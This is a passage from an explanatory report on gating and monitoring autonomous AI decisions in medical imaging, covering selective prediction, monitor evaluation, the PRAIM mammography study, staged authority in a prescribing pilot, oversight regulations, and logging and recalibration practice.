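| Never act | 0 | 0 | 9,500 | 200 | 200 |

Here the hard conditions catch 120 errors and the uncertainty estimate catches 300. Together they catch 400, so only 20 errors are caught by both. If they had caught mostly the same errors, the estimate would have added many stops but little safety.

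The full gate also appears safer than having radiologists read every film, but this assumes that their error rate is 2% on all films. The admitted films are probably easier. If radiologists err on only 1% of those, they would make 80 errors where the gate makes 100, and the hospital would be safer without the gate. The hospital can settle this by checking a sample of the radiologists' readings from shadow mode against later scans.

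Whatever these comparisons show, the gate must still meet the limit from the first stage. To show with 95% confidence that at most 0.1% of filed reports are wrong, the hospital can accept no more than three errors among 8,000 reports. This gate had 100 errors, so it does not meet the limit.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Selective Prediction in Brain-Tumour MRI Classification*, the system made 34 errors in 1,000 predictions. It withheld 18 predictions, 12 of which were wrong. The remaining 982 still contained 22 errors, so the error rate fell from 3.4% to 2.2%.

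### Judging a monitor by the errors it stops

Researchers often test a monitor by how well it recognises unfamiliar inputs. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that the test should instead count the wrong outputs the monitor stops. A network can be right about an unfamiliar image and wrong about a familiar one, so a monitor that perfectly separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs can still block correct outputs and let wrong ones through.

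"Unfamiliar" is also hard to define. In one experiment, brightening photographs in three steps lowered a network's accuracy from 93.7% to 80.4%, 55.2% and then 37.9%. There is no clear step at which the photographs became unfamiliar, but labelled data show directly which answers were wrong.

The researchers then simulated a perfect detector of unfamiliar images, using 27 test collections and two network designs. In some collections, the unfamiliar images showed objects outside the network's categories, so the network got all of them wrong. Even there, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of all errors, because the network also made mistakes on familiar images. It did worse when the unfamiliar images were blurred, brightened or deliberately altered. The results of a comparison of six real monitors also depended on whether the researchers counted unfamiliar images or errors.

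The share of errors that a detector of unfamiliar images stops depends on how many such images the test contains. Suppose a network is wrong on 60 of 1,000 familiar images and on all of 1,000 unfamiliar ones. A perfect detector would flag only the unfamiliar images, stopping 1,000 of 1,060 errors, or 94%. With only 50 unfamiliar images, which is closer to a normal week in a hospital, it would stop 50 of 110 errors, or 45%.

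Later work has adopted the criterion. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) uses it to study how to set a monitor's threshold, and Dario and colleagues, a team that includes some of the same researchers, applied it to the runway detector. They compared three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images. One checked whether the aircraft's position and angle were within the permitted range. Another looked for images with unusual brightness, colour saturation, detail or edges. The last looked for unusual activity inside the network, as a sign that its answer might be wrong. The final column follows from their figures:

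| Monitor | Wrong outputs stopped | Correct outputs stopped | Wrong outputs admitted | Error rate among admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% | 20.2% |
| Position rule | 4.6% | 15.9% | 15.6% | 19.6% |
| Unusual image | 4.1% | 15.0% | 16.1% | 19.9% |
| Unusual network activity | 4.0% | 6.6% | 16.2% | 18.1% |
| All three | 9.7% | 31.1% | 10.5% | 17.7% |

Together, the three monitors stopped nearly half of the wrong outputs, and the researchers conclude that they complement one another. But the monitors also stopped 40.8% of all images. Stopping the same number of images at random would have left wrong outputs on 12.0% of images, not much more than the 10.5% left with the monitors. The image monitor on its own did hardly better than chance.

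The image monitor was far more useful on damaged images. With a medium amount of added noise, the detector was wrong on 60% of images. The image monitor stopped every image, while the network-activity monitor caught only about one in sixteen wrong outputs. A hospital should therefore count errors on ordinary and shifted films separately, since a monitor that adds little on most days may be the one that works when a machine fails. Dario and colleagues judge that their monitors stop too many correct outputs for safety-critical systems.

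### Evidence from medicine

The largest relevant study is PRAIM, which Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues (2025) describe in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. It covered 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites between July 2021 and February 2023. Two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as is normal in Germany. Software from Vara, which has since obtained clearance for autonomous reporting, tagged the least suspicious exams as "normal". It also warned radiologists if they judged an exam unsuspicious that it had rated highly suspicious. It gave no prediction for the remaining exams.

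With the software, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it, an increase of 17.6% (95% confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%). Some of the extra cancers were at a very early stage and might never have caused harm. Radiologists using the software also recalled slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 per 1,000, compared with 38.3).

In PRAIM, exams were not randomised, and radiologists chose for each one whether to use the software. Some opened the exams tagged "normal" in the software but read the others in their usual program. This left fewer cancers in the AI group, and the researchers had to correct for this in their analysis. When the hospital group starts to use its gate, it should select the films for the gate at random, so that staff preferences can't distort the comparison.

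An autonomous gate would file the exams tagged "normal" without a radiologist reading them. Radiologists found cancer in 45 of these 262,055 exams, or 1.7 per 10,000. Eisemann and colleagues calculated that if nobody had read them, there would have been 56.7% fewer readings, and the AI group's cancer detection rate would still have been 16.7% above the control group's. But the 45 cancers are only those found at the time, and follow-up over two to three years will show how many others appeared later.

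The "normal" tag may also have led radiologists to look less carefully. Among exams with this tag, they found 1.3 cancers per 10,000 in the AI group and 2.3 in the control group, although chance or the way they chose exams could also explain the gap. Shadow mode can't detect this effect on radiologists because it hides the gate's decisions from them.

In a more recent mammography study, an AI system showed radiologists whether each of its predictions was a reliable positive, a reliable negative or uncertain, and advised them to rely on their own judgment for the uncertain cases. Hall (2026) reports the results from the 2026 annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*.

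| Reading method | Cancers found | "Negative" readings that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 61.7% | 66.4% |
| Standard AI | 73.3% | 71.1% |
| AI with reliability zones | 95% | 94.6% |

There was no significant difference in specificity, the share of healthy women correctly cleared. The article's summary gives 93% instead of 95%, and the article does not state the number of readers or cases. The test set must have differed greatly from ordinary screening, because a third of the "negative" readings without AI were wrong, whereas in PRAIM only about six women in 1,000 had a detected cancer. The study supports showing uncertainty to a radiologist, but it doesn't test a system that acts alone. Manisha Bahl, one of the researchers, called for larger studies of readers and tests on more varied populations.

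*AI Refuses Unclear Chest X-Rays to Cut Errors* (Yesil, 2026) summarises a study from the journal *Scientific Reports*. *Multi-pathology Chest X-ray Classification with Rejection Mechanisms* (Aperstein, Tzahar and colleagues, 2025) appears to describe an earlier version of that study. Its model gives a probability p for each of four conditions, including fluid around the lungs and an enlarged heart. The model abstains when the entropy of a prediction exceeds a threshold. Entropy is highest when p is 0.5.

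According to Yesil, withholding 30% of predictions raised balanced accuracy by 0.07 to 0.09 and reduced balanced error by 25% to 36%. Balanced accuracy is the average of accuracy on patients with the condition and accuracy on patients without it. ApartsinProjects' *Selective Multipathology Chest X-Ray Classification via Rejection Mechanisms* (2026), a June revision, gives a wider range, 0.04 to 0.09, on a test set of 11,212 X-rays and reports that the benefit also appeared on two other collections.

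Yesil's figures imply a balanced error of between 12% and 27% among the predictions the model did make. That may be acceptable for a tool that assists radiologists, but not for one that replaces their reading. The rule in the earlier version would also be wrong for the hospital's gate, because it accepts an image if the model is confident about at least one of the four conditions. A "normal" report means that all four are absent, so the model must be confident about every one.

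Withholding a model's most uncertain predictions can make its results worse. Lechuga López, Shamout and Rudner (2026), in *An Empirical Analysis of Calibration and Selective Prediction*, tested models that predict 25 conditions in intensive-care patients from health records and chest X-rays. They measured how well each model ranked patients who had a condition above those who didn't, where 0.5 is chance. The best-known model that combined both data sources scored 0.739 on all patients. When it withheld its most uncertain predictions, its score, averaged over a range of thresholds, fell to 0.705.

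The score fell because the model was poorly calibrated for individual conditions, especially rare ones, which its low overall calibration error concealed. A standard recalibration left the score at 0.705. Giving more weight to rare conditions during training raised it to 0.764, even though the overall calibration error more than doubled. The score measures ranking, so its fall does not prove that the error rate among admitted cases rose. But because the score can fall this way, the hospital has to run its own past films through the gate, and check each condition separately, before it assumes that holding back uncertain cases helps.

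### Authority that depends on a track record

A regulator can also limit a system's authority without using any estimate of uncertainty. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026) describes a state-approved pilot that began on 5 October 2026. An AI system from the company Nolla Health can prescribe acne treatments to new patients without a doctor's visit. Its authority grows in three steps:

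| Patients | Physician's role |
|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription before it takes effect |
| Up to the 500th | Reviews the decisions afterwards |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample |

The steps depend on how many patients the system has treated, not on how uncertain it is about the next one. A hard condition also limits the possible harm, since the system can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin.

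A track record shows only average performance, and a short one is weak evidence even of that. If physicians find no serious errors in the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of serious errors could still be as high as 3%, at 95% confidence. If they find none in the first 500, it could still be as high as 0.6%. That may be low enough for an acne cream, but it is six times the hospital group's limit for filed reports. A track record also cannot identify the one patient in the next hundred whose case is unusual. An uncertainty estimate might identify that patient, but this has to be tested.

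The hospital can combine the gate with human review that is reduced in steps. A radiologist could confirm every report that the gate admits until the error rate falls to the agreed limit, then review reports on the day of filing, and later read only a random sample. The gate would continue to hold back uncertain films at every step. To advance, the system should have to process a minimum number of films without exceeding a maximum number of errors. If only the number of films counted, a system could advance despite making many errors. A new model should start at the first step because it has no track record.

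### What standards and laws require

Regulators ask for monitoring and human control much more clearly than for any particular estimate of uncertainty. In aviation, Grosvenor and colleagues list concept papers from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (2024 and 2026), a US Federal Aviation Administration document (2024), and a process standard that SAE International and EUROCAE are still developing. By their account, these texts and the related research call for an independent monitor on the learned component, hard constraints on what it can do, human supervision, and explicit handling of uncertainty and unfamiliar inputs. Their company builds software on this pattern, so they have an interest in this reading, but they acknowledge that the texts do not form a single certification regime.

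UN Regulation No. 157 has applied to automated lane-keeping systems since January 2021 in countries that have adopted it. The system must recognise when it is reaching the limits of its permitted conditions and ask the driver to take over. If the driver does not respond, it must carry out a manoeuvre that minimises risk. It must also record these events. ISO/PAS 8800, a voluntary specification from December 2024, covers the safety of AI in road vehicles more generally.

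The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since May 2021, requires manufacturers to collect and analyse data on a device's performance throughout its life, but it has no specific rule on the uncertainty of individual predictions. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration issued final guidance in December 2024 that lets a manufacturer seek approval for planned changes in advance. The manufacturer describes each change, such as retraining a model, and how it will test the result. It can then make the change without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

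The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, goes further on human oversight. For high-risk systems, it requires that the people in charge can understand the system's limits, remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, and override or stop it. These systems must also log events automatically, and providers must state their accuracy in the instructions for use and monitor them after sale. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) explains that an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

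None of these texts prescribes conformal prediction, a value for alpha or an acceptable error rate among admitted cases. A hospital can therefore comply with them and still choose an unsafe threshold, which is another reason to set its limits before testing.

### What to log and when to recalibrate

The log should let an investigator reconstruct any decision and let the hospital repeat its error count at any time. Besides the input, model version, probabilities and threshold, it needs:

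- the result of every hard condition, including those that passed, to show which ones catch errors that the others miss
- the version of the request that the gate checked and the version in force when the report went out
- the fallback used, how long the film waited and what the radiologist concluded
- the probability with which the system selected the film for a random audit
- any later diagnosis that contradicts the report

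The gate has to log admitted films as fully as stopped ones. If it records the uncertainty estimate for both, then before changing the threshold, the hospital can calculate how many films the new one would have admitted.

Software changes often. During the 20 months of PRAIM, Vara updated its product ten times and the AI models three times. Zheng and colleagues recommend treating the contract between components as a versioned document that changes with the model, its training data, its conditions of use and the evidence from operation. For the hospital group, each kind of change requires different tests:

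| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New or retrained model, or new labels | Calibration and all tests from the replay onwards |
| New X-ray machine, image software or hospital | Calibration and error count for the affected films, then shadow mode |
| New threshold or alpha | Error count and reviewers' workload |
| Hard condition added or removed | Error count among admitted films |
| New review team or way of displaying results | Reviewers' error rates |

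Changing a hard condition leaves the conformal cut-off valid for the same population of films, but it changes which of them the gate admits. The error rate among admitted films can therefore rise even though the model has not changed.

Some changes are not announced, so the hospital also needs numerical triggers. If the gate normally admits 60% of 7,000 films a week, chance will usually move that figure by less than about 1.2 percentage points. A rise to 63% should start an investigation in which radiologists read a random sample of the newly admitted films. In PRAIM, the developers had set the threshold to tag an average of 60% of exams as normal, but the software tagged 56.7% of 461,818 exams, a difference far too large to be chance. That difference made the system more cautious, but if the hospital sees an equal difference in the other direction, it should return the affected films to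 radiologists until it has found the cause.
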